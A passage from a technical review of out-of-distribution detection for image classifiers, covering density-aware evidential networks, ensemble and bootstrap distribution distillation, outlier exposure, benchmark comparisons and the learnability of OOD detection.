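*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) combines spectral normalisation with a density fitted after training. The method, DAEDL, first trains an evidential network with the original evidential loss, but with α_k = exp(z_k) and no prior of one per class. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, as VOS does, but gives each class its own covariance matrix.

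For a new input, DAEDL computes the log density of the features under all the Gaussians together and rescales it to a number s between 0 and 1. The lowest log density in the training set becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and anything outside this range is cut off. The final output is

α_k = exp(s z_k)

With logits of (4, 0, 0), S is 56.6 for s = 1, 9.4 for s = 0.5 and 3 for s = 0. The predicted class is the same for any s above zero. The density therefore only weakens the network's output, whereas in a Posterior Network it supplies all the evidence.

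The rescaling is fragile because it depends on the single least typical training example. If log densities in the training set run from 100 to 200, a new input with a log density of 50 gets s = 0. But if the training set also contains one corrupted image with a log density of −900, the same input gets s = 0.86 and the model treats it as familiar. Using a low percentile instead of the minimum would avoid this.

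Yoon and Kim report better detection than earlier evidential methods. The table gives AUC-PR with S as the score, and accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST against KMNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 94.6 | 77.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| Original evidential method | 96.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Fisher-EDL | 98.3 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
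| DAEDL | 99.9 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 |

Some of the lead in accuracy over the Posterior Network may come from the data split. Yoon and Kim took the Posterior Network's accuracy from the 2020 paper, where the model was trained on only 60% of the images. The same model reached 90.1% on the standard split.

The ablation shows less clearly what the density contributes. With maximum probability as the score, the new form of α alone gave an AUC-PR of 80.4% against SVHN. Adding the density raised this to 85.0%, adding spectral normalisation instead raised it to 84.5%, and adding both raised it to 85.5%. Once the encoder had spectral normalisation, the density therefore added only one point, which is within the variation between runs. The density and spectral normalisation seem to provide much the same benefit.

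It is also unclear why spectral normalisation helped. Yoon and Kim prove that their model's uncertainty reflects distance in input space, but the proof requires residual layers, and the VGG-16 in their CIFAR-10 experiments has none. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.1% with spectral normalisation, so it may have helped by improving the features in general.

Detecting slightly altered images is a stricter test of whether uncertainty reflects distance from the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DAEDL's AUC-PR rose from 57.9% for the mildest corruption to 77.7% for the most severe, compared with 56.4% and 75.0% for the maximum probability from a plain softmax classifier. The density had a much larger effect on corrupted MNIST digits, where DAEDL reached 92.4% and the softmax classifier 78.5%. Yoon and Kim themselves warn that the feature density may not capture uncertainty accurately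 in complex settings.

### Fitting a density to an existing classifier

A density fitted after training works with any trained classifier and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The encoder is also no longer pushed to pack the codes together, because it isn't trained on a loss that rewards high density. Charpentier and colleagues tried this with their own flows and got mixed results. AUC-PR rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on Segment but fell from 88.7% to 71.8% on Sensorless Drive.

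Others have applied the idea to large image classifiers without a Dirichlet output. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple estimate, such as a mixture of Gaussians, and trains an energy function to correct it. It reports the best results at the time on CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a small flow to the rescaled features of a pretrained classifier and achieves competitive detection on small and large datasets. The flow trains for one epoch, and the paper lists this deliberate under-training among the conditions for good results, which suggests that the most accurate density estimate is not always the best for detection.

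None of these methods can recover information that the classifier has discarded. A pretrained network with a wide range of features should discard less, but its feature vectors are long, which makes their density hard to estimate. A Gaussian over 512 features has 131,328 separate variances and covariances. A covariance matrix estimated from a single class with 512 or fewer examples, such as ten X-rays of a rare disease, has no inverse, so the density is undefined without some correction.

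*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also calls direct density estimation unreliable on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, because of their high dimensionality. It instead measures how unfamiliar a feature vector is by its cosine distance to the nearest class mean, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A vector that points in the same direction as a class mean has a distance of 0, and one at 60 degrees to the nearest mean has a distance of 0.5. This needs only one average per class, which even ten X-rays can provide. But a cosine distance does not integrate to one as a density does, so a model that used it as evidence would lose the budget that limits S away from the data.

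## Can several ordinary models teach one evidential model?

Disagreement between ordinary classifiers can also help identify unfamiliar inputs. If several networks trained on the same in-distribution (ID) data give different answers for an input, the training data probably do not determine the answer. Measuring this disagreement directly requires running every network on every input. With distillation, these networks run only during training, as teachers for a single evidential network, the student, which learns to predict the spread of their answers. The teachers need only ID data and ordinary labels.

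### Why separately trained models disagree

Training pushes every network towards the right answers on the training examples, so networks with different starting weights end up with similar outputs on those examples. On other inputs, the loss does not constrain the outputs, so they depend on the starting weights, the order of the training examples and the features each network came to rely on. Suppose three networks learned to tell horses from cars, one mainly by legs, one by fur and one by the background. They would agree on nearly all photographs of horses, but may well disagree about a wooden chair in a field, which has legs and a horse's usual background but no fur.

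Nothing guarantees such disagreement. A logistic regression on overlapping classes has a single best set of weights, so models with different starting weights reach the same solution and agree everywhere, including in the regions where S wrongly grows. Deep networks have many good solutions, but they can still share a mistake. All three networks might classify a moose in a field as a horse because it has legs, fur and the kind of background found in horse photos.

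### From predictions to a Dirichlet

Here are three models' probability vectors for a familiar and an unfamiliar input, with the Dirichlet distribution under which each set of vectors is most likely:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Fitted α | S | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.94, 0.04, 0.02) | (117, 9.0, 4.5) | 130 | 0.007 |
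| unfamiliar | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) | (1.23, 1.03, 0.92) | 3.2 | 0.25 |

The fit for the unfamiliar input is almost the flat Dirichlet, although nobody labelled that input as unfamiliar.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teachers' average prediction, which loses this information. The average for the unfamiliar input is (0.40, 0.32, 0.28), and an ambiguous input for which all three models output exactly that vector would give the same target. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, therefore trained a student with a Dirichlet output on the individual predictions. With M teachers, and p^(m) for the prediction of teacher m, the loss on one input is

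L = −(1/M) Σ_m ln Dir(p^(m) | α(x))

= Σ_k ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(S) − Σ_k (α_k − 1) (1/M) Σ_m ln p_k^(m)

The loss is lowest when ψ(α_k) − ψ(S) equals the teachers' average ln p_k for every class. Solving these equations gave the fits in the table.

Minimising this loss amounts to using the forward divergence, which wrongly lowered S on ambiguous inputs in the first Prior Networks. Here only disagreement between the teachers lowers S, so it stays high on ambiguous inputs, which good teachers all place at about the same point between the corners of the simplex.

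### Getting the student to train

On training images, the teachers' predictions usually lie very close to a corner of the simplex, while an untrained student's Dirichlet has most of its density near the centre. The two barely overlap, which makes the loss hard to minimise. Malinin and colleagues solved this with temperature annealing, dividing the logits of both teachers and student by a temperature T that started high and was lowered to 1 during training. A high T moves the teachers' predictions towards the centre. For a teacher with logits (8, 1, 0), the prediction is (0.999, 0.001, 0.0003) at T = 1 and (0.51, 0.26, 0.23) at T = 10.

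On CIFAR-10 they kept the temperature T at 10 for the first 30 epochs, lowered it steadily to 1 over the next 30 and left it there for the last 30. Starting temperatures below 5 did not work well, and 20 was no better than 10. They also mixed a tiny amount of the uniform distribution into every prediction, because the logarithm is undefined when the computer rounds a probability to zero.

Annealing is not enough when there are many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) traced the problem to the gradients. In an example with 1,000 classes, the student starts from the flat Dirichlet and the teachers give the correct class a probability of 0.9999. The gradient then has a size of 7.5 for the correct class's logit and 8.6 for each of the 999 others. With cross-entropy, the sizes would be 0.999 and 0.001. The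 student therefore spends its training on tiny differences between the probabilities of classes that hardly matter.

Their remedy is to fit a Dirichlet to the teachers' predictions first and then train the student to match it. With m̄_k for the teachers' average probability of class k, they estimate its total concentration as

S ≈ (K − 1) / (2 Σ_k m̄_k [ln m̄_k − (1/M) Σ_m ln p_k^(m)])

For the two inputs in the table, this gives totals of 128 and 2.7, close to the exact fits. The method multiplies the average probabilities by this total, adds one to every parameter, and trains with the reverse divergence. It worked on ImageNet and on a translation task with 40,000 classes. On both, training with the original loss or the forward divergence did not begin to converge.

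### Three sources of teachers

Teachers can differ in their starting weights, in random noise applied inside a single network, or in their training data. Shen and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10, with 100 predictions per image in each case and mutual information as the score:

| Source of variety | Teacher networks to train | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
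| Random starting weights | 100 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Dropout in one network | 1 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| Random subsets of the data | 100 | 97.2 | 89.6 |

Dropout randomly disturbs a network's internal values, so repeated passes give different predictions. It needs by far the least computation of any source of teacher predictions. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) went further and trained teacher and student together as one network. For each training image, the network computes its features once, multiplies them by several samples of random noise with mean one, and passes each result through the last layer. These noisy predictions serve as the teachers and are trained on the labels. The same layer without noise outputs the student's Dirichlet, which is trained to match a Dirichlet fitted to the noisy predictions. The only extra computation in training is the repeated use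 of the last layer.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD test data, this network reached an AUROC of 86.0% using predictive entropy as the score. An ordinary network reached 81.8% and an ensemble of five 87.2%, but the ensemble took five times as long per image. Shen and colleagues reported lower figures, but they used a simpler version that trained the network first and distilled its dropout predictions afterwards, so their results do not directly test the joint method. Adding noise just before the last layer is also limited because all the teachers share the same features, so feature collapse affects them all alike.

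The third source, bootstrap distillation, is Shen and colleagues' own proposal. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and train one network on each. (A classical bootstrap would draw examples with replacement.) If a prediction depends on a handful of examples, it will change when a subset lacks some of them, so disagreement among the networks reflects how much data supports the prediction.

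Uncertainty from this source should therefore shrink as data accumulates, unlike the uncertainty of evidential models trained only on ordinary labels. When Shen and colleagues trained on increasingly large datasets, the student's average mutual information fell steadily towards zero, as expected. They have no proof that this holds for deep networks and leave one to future work.

In the earlier example, a model counts labels among n similar examples. With two equally likely classes, its predicted probability has a standard deviation across 80% subsets of about 0.025 for n = 100 and 0.0025 for n = 10,000, so a rare disease with few X-rays would get a lower S than a common one, as it should. But the subsets understate the uncertainty because they overlap heavily, and completely new training sets would give twice the standard deviation. Neural networks also vary for other reasons, so the factor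 of two need not hold for them.

Better detection requires many teachers. Shen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 bootstrap networks, and average AUROC improved with the number, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Training 100 networks on 80% of the data takes about 80 times as much computation as training one on all of it for the same number of epochs, and training the student adds to that. With random starting weights, Malinin and colleagues found no conclusive gain beyond 20 teachers, so fewer than 100 may be enough in that case. The trained student needs a single forward pass however many teachers it had.

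### What happens away from the training inputs

The reason to use several teachers is that they disagree on unfamiliar inputs. But the student learns only from their predictions on training inputs, where they disagree least, so its output on other inputs is again extrapolation.

Malinin and colleagues showed the consequence with three noisy spiral arms in the plane, one per class, and an ensemble of 100 teachers. The student classified almost as well as the ensemble, with an error of 12.5% against 12.4%, and its mutual information was sensible near the data. Further out, it was low in some patches where the ensemble's was high. They then sampled a thick ring of points far from the data and trained the student on the teachers' predictions there as well. This corrected the student's uncertainty and hardly changed its error.

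They did the same with images, using CIFAR-100 as the auxiliary inputs for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 for the other two ID datasets. The AUROCs below use predictive entropy for the single network and mutual information for the rest:

| ID data | OOD test | Single network (%) | Ensemble (%) | Student (%) | Student with auxiliary inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
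| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 67.5 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the student without auxiliary inputs was 2 to 5 points below its teachers. The CIFAR-10 student was no better than a single network against TinyImageNet. Auxiliary inputs closed more than half of the gap each time. They did not help on TinyImageNet.

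Auxiliary inputs are an outlier training set, so a student that uses them no longer trains on ID data alone. But they are easier to find than outliers for a Prior Network, because the teachers' predictions supply the target and nobody has to decide which inputs are OOD. If a familiar image ends up in the pool, the teachers' predictions for it agree. Contamination should therefore do little harm here, whereas in a Prior Network it lowers S on ID inputs. The method also worked better with an unsuitable set. With the same CIFAR-10 images as outliers, a Prior Network for CIFAR-100 reached only 72.7% against TinyImageNet.

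Malinin and colleagues found that their students were generally more uncertain than the ensemble on OOD images. They suggest that the teachers' predictions can form shapes that a Dirichlet cannot match, such as two separate clusters, and that minimising the loss then tends to produce a distribution that is too wide. This did not seem to hurt detection, since the students were still more uncertain about OOD inputs than ID inputs.

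Very accurate teachers disagree even less on the training data. Fathullah and Gales could not use ensemble distribution distillation with DenseNet networks on CIFAR-100, because the teachers' extreme confidence on the training data made it unstable. This should be less of a problem with bootstrap teachers, since each training image is missing from about 20 of the 100 subsets. The networks trained on those subsets treat the image as they would a new ID image, which may partly explain the method's good results.

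Another remedy is to alter the training images until the teachers disagree. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) picks one teacher at random, computes a small change to the image that shifts this teacher's output, and trains on all the teachers' predictions for the altered image. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) looks for changes that make the teachers disagree while the student's subnetworks still agree, which improved results further. Both methods train several students or subnetworks instead of a Dirichlet output, but the altered images would also work for training one. Because these images stay close to the training data, they are unlikely to fill distant gaps like those around the spirals.

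### Computing the Dirichlet without a student

Extrapolation by a student stops being a problem if the teachers themselves process every new input. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, do this with dropout. They run an ordinary classifier 100 times on each input and take the mean m and variance v of the predicted class's probability. Rearranging the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet gives

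S = m(1 − m) / v − 1

and they use K / S as the uncertainty. If the three models in the first table were three dropout passes, S would be 45 for the familiar input and 0.85 for the unfamiliar one. K / S would then be 0.07 and 3.5. Without a prior of one per class, K / S has no upper limit and is only useful for ranking.

On MNIST, the median uncertainty was 0.33 for test digits, 0.53 for noisy digits and 19.2 for FashionMNIST images. Hoblos and colleagues also trained a classifier on records of Titanic passengers and tested it on data about forest fires. The median uncertainty rose from 0.026 to 2.0 with the dropout method but fell from 0.57 to 0.003 with the original evidential method, another case of evidence growing where there is no data. On noisy passenger records, however, the dropout method's median uncertainty barely changed, at 0.028, although accuracy fell from 78% to 63%.

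These are small tests with very obvious OOD data, and medians do not show how far the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap. The method also needs 100 passes per input, so it loses the main practical advantage of an evidential model. One could train a student to predict the computed S in a single pass, but the student would again have to extrapolate.

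## Do methods without outliers detect as well as methods with them?

On far OOD inputs, good methods that train without outliers detect about as well as methods that train with them. On near OOD inputs, a well-chosen outlier set usually helps, though training on it can also fail badly. Published comparisons disagree sharply, and differences in how researchers trained and tested the models explain at least as much of the disagreement as differences between the methods.

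### Nine evidential methods under the same conditions

Shen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained nine evidential methods with the same image networks and tested each against four kinds of OOD image: SVHN, FashionMNIST, TinyImageNet, and ID test images damaged by blurring, shuffled pixels or altered contrast. Each test used 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and mutual information as the score, the AUROCs over five runs were:

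| Method | Outliers in training | SVHN (%) | TinyImageNet (%) | Mean of all four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse | CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| Belief matching | none | 97.5 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Original evidential method | none | 96.2 | 86.3 | 92.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | none | 91.3 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| Posterior Network | none | 94.4 | 86.3 | 91.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | none | 17.8 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
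| Ensemble distillation | none | 95.8 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
| Dropout distillation | none | 89.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Bootstrap distillation | none | 97.2 | 89.6 | 94.9 |

The only method trained with outliers came second to last. The Natural Posterior Network came last, because its mutual information was higher for the ID image in about four out of five pairs of one ID and one OOD image. Its differential entropy still gave an AUROC of 67.0% on SVHN, so its outputs did contain some information about which images were unfamiliar. The mutual information result is so far below chance that it may have more to do with the reproduction or the score than with the method.

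The order changes with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and TinyImageNet as the Prior Network's outlier set:

| Method | SVHN (%) | TinyImageNet (%) | Mean of all four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse | 74.8 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| Belief matching | 71.5 | 71.4 | 70.6 |
| Original evidential method | 68.7 | 73.7 | 66.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 71.3 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| Posterior Network | 75.9 | 64.4 | 67.3 |
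| Natural Posterior Network | 56.4 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Ensemble distillation | 78.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| Dropout distillation | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58.8 |

Here the Prior Network and belief matching have the same mean. The Prior Network did best of these methods on the damaged images (72.9%, against 64.8% for belief matching), but a classifier should perhaps try to classify those images rather than reject them. Belief matching was unstable on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points across runs.

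Ensemble distillation clearly outperformed both, and using differential entropy as the score raised its results to 82.0% on SVHN and 83.2% on TinyImageNet. Shen and colleagues report that ensemble and bootstrap distillation beat the other methods by the widest margin on CIFAR-100. Taken at face value, the benchmark results favour using computation to train many teachers over collecting outliers.

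### Two Prior Networks, 19 points apart

Corbière also trained an evidential model on CIFAR-10 with the reverse loss and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and scored it by mutual information. Against TinyImageNet it reached 92.6%, where the benchmark's Prior Network reached 74.0%. Malinin and Gales had reported 95.7% for their own model. Since belief matching is the reverse Prior Network loss without its outlier term, both studies also show roughly what adding the outliers did:

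| Study | Without outliers (%) | With CIFAR-100 as outliers (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbière | 80.6 | 92.6 | +12.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | 87.4 | 74.0 | −13.4 |

Outliers improved detection in one study by about as much as they worsened it in the other. Chance cannot explain this difference, because the 74.0% result had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. The choice of score also explains little of it, since the benchmark's Prior Network reached 77.4% with differential entropy, which closes only about 3 points of the 19-point gap.

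All the models in the benchmark were trained under the same unusual conditions. The image network compressed each CIFAR-10 image to six features before the final layers, training used only 80% of the usual images, and the learning rate stayed constant. These conditions can't be the whole explanation, because belief matching did well under them. The six-feature layer might still do more harm when models train with outliers, since the same six features then have to separate the ten classes from each other and from the outliers.

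The more likely causes are specific to outlier training. Shen and colleagues point to BatchNorm, which is the best-supported cause because removing it improved detection on all four test sets. But an ablation within one set of experiments cannot show how much of the gap to another study BatchNorm explains.

Unstable training is another possible explanation. The Prior Network's losses fluctuated strongly, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the ID data and the outliers. They therefore kept the version of the model with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class has the largest parameter, so this rule could easily pick a version whose S separated ID images from outliers poorly. They could instead have kept the version that best detected a held-out part of CIFAR-100, since the method needs outliers anyway.

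The target strength may also matter. The benchmark's default setting, λ = 0.0001, corresponds to ν = 10,000. If it applied to the Prior Network too, the ID examples would have dominated the loss. The formula for the reverse divergence shows by how much, for ten classes:

| Target strength ν | Loss when an ID example gets the flat output | Loss when an outlier gets the full ID output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
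| 100 | 254 | 20.5 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 28,220 | 61.1 | 462 |

The benchmark gave outliers a weight of γ = 5 on CIFAR-10, which reduces the second ratio to about 92, still more than seven times the ratio for ν = 100 and γ = 1. An ideal network would rank inputs the same way for any ν and γ, but a real one that trains for a limited time may hardly learn from the outliers. This is a conjecture, and separating it from the other two causes would require runs that change one setting at a time.

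Something fairly clearly went wrong with the Prior Network on CIFAR-100. It was trained with TinyImageNet images as outliers and then had to detect other TinyImageNet images, which is about the easiest test an outlier-trained model can get. It reached 61.6%, ten points less than belief matching, which had never seen such images. Some TinyImageNet classes resemble CIFAR-100 classes, so contamination may have contributed, but the similarity also makes the test harder for belief matching.

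The benchmark is therefore good evidence that outlier training fails easily under ordinary settings, but weak evidence of how well a properly trained Prior Network detects out-of-distribution examples. In the best results across studies, outlier-trained models score 92.6% and 95.7% on TinyImageNet, 3 to 6 points above bootstrap distillation (89.6%), though the networks differ. On SVHN, outlier training could improve on belief matching by at most 2.5 points.

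### The same question for ordinary classifiers

Softmax classifiers offer more evidence, because far more researchers have tested them. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark, fixes the datasets, the outlier sets and the division into near and far OOD. The experiments by Wan and colleagues on relabelled outliers used this arrangement, and from their figures one can calculate how much plain outlier exposure added to the AUROC of maximum probability:

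| ID data | Near OOD (points) | Far OOD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | +8.0 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.2 | −1.9 |

The gain was larger on near OOD each time. But maximum probability is the simplest detector, so these differences are larger than what outliers add to a good one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes LogitNorm, which divides the logits by their overall length during training so that the network cannot lower its loss just by making them larger. LogitNorm uses only ID data. On far OOD, it matched outlier exposure for both CIFAR datasets and beat it for ImageNet-200. On near OOD, it was slightly behind for CIFAR-10 and about ten points behind for CIFAR-100, though TinyImageNet supplied both the outliers and one of the near test sets.

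### Diseased apple leaves

Standard benchmarks consist mostly of small photographs of everyday things. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested several detectors on a narrower task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. Shah trained a ResNet-18, already pretrained on ImageNet, on 8,527 leaf images. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of images of objects outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes, chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them.

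The test sets contained cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as near OOD. Apart from WOODS, which trained on the outliers mixed with unlabelled leaf images, each method either used the labelled outliers or none:

| Method | Outliers | Cars, AUROC (%) | Textures, AUROC (%) | Flowers, AUROC (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | none | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
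| Energy score | none | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | none | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| Outlier exposure | labelled | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy loss | labelled | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Extra class for outliers | labelled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |
| WOODS | mixed, unlabelled | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 91.6 |

The plain classifier was more confident about flowers than about leaves, and using the energy score (−ln S) did not help. Learned features therefore do not guarantee that S falls on unfamiliar images, although they seem to have this effect on CIFAR-10. A network that distinguishes leaf diseases may respond to spots and colours that many flowers also have.

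Training with the energy loss raised the AUROC on flowers by 55 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. This loss sets targets for S in almost the same way as a Prior Network's loss, so the result is encouraging for evidential training with outliers, although the experiment did not include an evidential model.

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it requires labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 labelled images. Both adjusted an existing classifier at a low learning rate, whereas the model with the extra class was trained from the ImageNet weights, which may explain part of its lead. Its near-perfect result also suggests that the task is easy for a model with any reasonable outliers. All the ID images show apple leaves, so a network can learn what they have in common and reject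 everything else. That approach would not work for a hospital that wants to detect an unknown disease in otherwise ordinary X-rays.

Cars were about as hard to detect as flowers for most methods, although a person would call cars far OOD. "Near" and "far" describe how similar images look to people, and a network's features may rank that similarity differently.

The study also confirms that outlier training easily goes wrong. With a high learning rate and a large outlier weight, outlier exposure made the model's predictions nearly uniform on leaf images too. In early runs of WOODS, the penalty for breaking its conditions grew without limit and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty, which the original method does not do.

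### What an evidential output adds to a distance

The plain leaf classifier's features separated flowers from leaves better than its softmax score did. Shah measured the cosine distance from each test image's features to those of the five nearest training images. This distance reached an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost the same as outlier exposure with maximum probability (82.6%), and required no outliers or further training. The softmax score's AUROC on flowers is 58% in the study's text and 41.5% in its table, both far lower than the distance's. After training with the energy loss, the same distance reached 98%, so a better score and good outliers can complement each other.

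Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared distances with an evidential model directly. The ID data were CIFAR-10 and the network was again a ResNet-18. The OOD images came from SVHN, from 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, and from random noise. The Mahalanobis distance in the table measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction:

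| Score | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Noise (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| Energy | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Vacuity, original evidential method | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Variance of five networks | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 67.9 |
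| GOEN | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

Vacuity did worse than the nearest-neighbour distance on every test set, and slightly worse than maximum probability on average. Much of the nearest-neighbour distance's good average comes from its result on random noise, which few applications need to detect. On the other two datasets, the ensemble did better than the nearest-neighbour distance.

GOEN, Ray's own method, uses a Mahalanobis distance based on features from an early and a late layer, along with two other scores. A small network trained on ID images, noise and 5,000 SVHN images combines the three scores into one. GOEN is therefore trained on outliers, unlike the other methods in the table.

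An ordinary softmax output and the distance to the training data can together do most of what a Dirichlet does. If the classifier gives two classes 0.5 each and the distance is small, the training data contain similar images and the input is probably ambiguous. If the distance is large, the input is probably unfamiliar. Separating these two cases is the Dirichlet's main theoretical advantage over outlier exposure, but this pair of scores also separates them.

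An evidential output is still more convenient, because it comes from a single network and needs no stored examples. A nearest-neighbour search over CIFAR-10 has to store the features of every training image. For 45,000 images with 512 features each, that is about 23 million numbers, or 92 megabytes, which is small but grows with the dataset. A Dirichlet can also learn from outliers or from several teachers, which a fixed distance cannot do. But for detection alone, neither study gives a reason to prefer vacuity to a distance.

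### What makes a comparison unfair

Weak baselines distort Ray's comparison more than anything else. The evidential model classified only 82.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the ordinary network 87.1%. An ensemble of five networks of the same design reached 95.3%, which would be hard if each were only 87% accurate, so the single network probably stopped training too early. Energy and both plain distances used the single network's features, while GOEN used a network that was 93.1% accurate. Some of GOEN's lead over them probably comes from better features rather than from its scoring.

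An ablation suggests that including SVHN images in GOEN's training neither helped nor hurt detection noticeably, even though one of the tests uses other images from the same collection. In an earlier version of the method, leaving SVHN out and training with noise alone changed the AUROC on SVHN from 91.6% to 92.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ray's text reports a fall to 89.1%, but in the table that figure belongs to CIFAR-100.

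Models trained with outliers generally have an advantage when the OOD test images come from the same source as the training outliers. A developer who doesn't know what inputs the model will receive can't rely on that advantage.

Tuning on the test data is harder to notice. Lee and colleagues disclosed that they chose their generator's settings using images from each OOD test set. The benchmark of Shen and colleagues may contain a milder case. They measured how detection depends on λ using the same four OOD datasets as in the final comparison. The smallest value they tried did best, and it is also the default for the comparison. If they chose it because it did best, the figures for belief matching and similar methods are somewhat too high.

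Chance alone can produce a gain this way. Suppose ten settings are equally good, with a true AUROC of 85%, and their results on a particular test set scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 88% on average. A researcher who tries ten settings for a new method and one for each baseline would therefore see an average improvement of about three points even if the method were no better than the baselines.

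### Testing with a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol that removes two of these problems. It uses three datasets:

1. The source dataset supplies the ID examples.
2. A validation dataset supplies OOD examples for training the detector, choosing its settings and fixing its threshold.
3. A target dataset supplies the OOD examples for the final test, and nobody may use it before then.

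The procedure repeats this with different datasets in the second and third roles and averages the results. A detector that has only learned to recognise its validation dataset will do badly on the target dataset, though it would look excellent in a test with only two datasets. Shafaei and colleagues applied the protocol to a broad range of existing methods, found low accuracy on realistic images and concluded that the methods were not reliable in practice.

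Corbière's comparison of outlier sets fits this scheme, with CIFAR-10 as the source and TinyImageNet as the target. The best outlier set raised AUROC by 12 points, but the average AUROC over CIFAR-100, LSUN and SVHN was 84.7%, a gain of about 4 points.

A developer who can recognise a good outlier set in advance may expect close to the larger of the two gains. If the developer has to pick a set without knowing what the model will encounter, they should expect the average gain, with a real chance that the model will detect worse than the one trained without outliers.

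The protocol lets methods without outliers use the validation dataset to choose their settings, so the comparison is on equal terms. But it does not make the baselines stronger, and the result still depends on which datasets the researcher includes. If every validation and target dataset consists of web photographs, the average does not measure how well the methods work on X-rays.

### When is a guarantee possible?

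Every result so far concerns particular datasets. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method that sees only labelled ID data can have a general guarantee. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough ID data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier for every combination of ID and OOD distributions that the problem allows. Errors include both assigning an ID example to the wrong class and misjudging whether an example is OOD.

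A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose that the ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, all from one class, and that half of the inputs in use are OOD. In one situation the OOD inputs lie between 2 and 3. In another they lie between 0.75 and 1, on top of some of the ID inputs:

| Detector | Errors, OOD between 2 and 3 (%) | Errors, OOD between 0.75 and 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| accepts 0 to 1 | 0 | 50 |
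| accepts 0 to 0.75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The two situations have the same training data but different best detectors. An algorithm trained only on ID data therefore cannot determine which detector to choose, and more ID examples would not change this.

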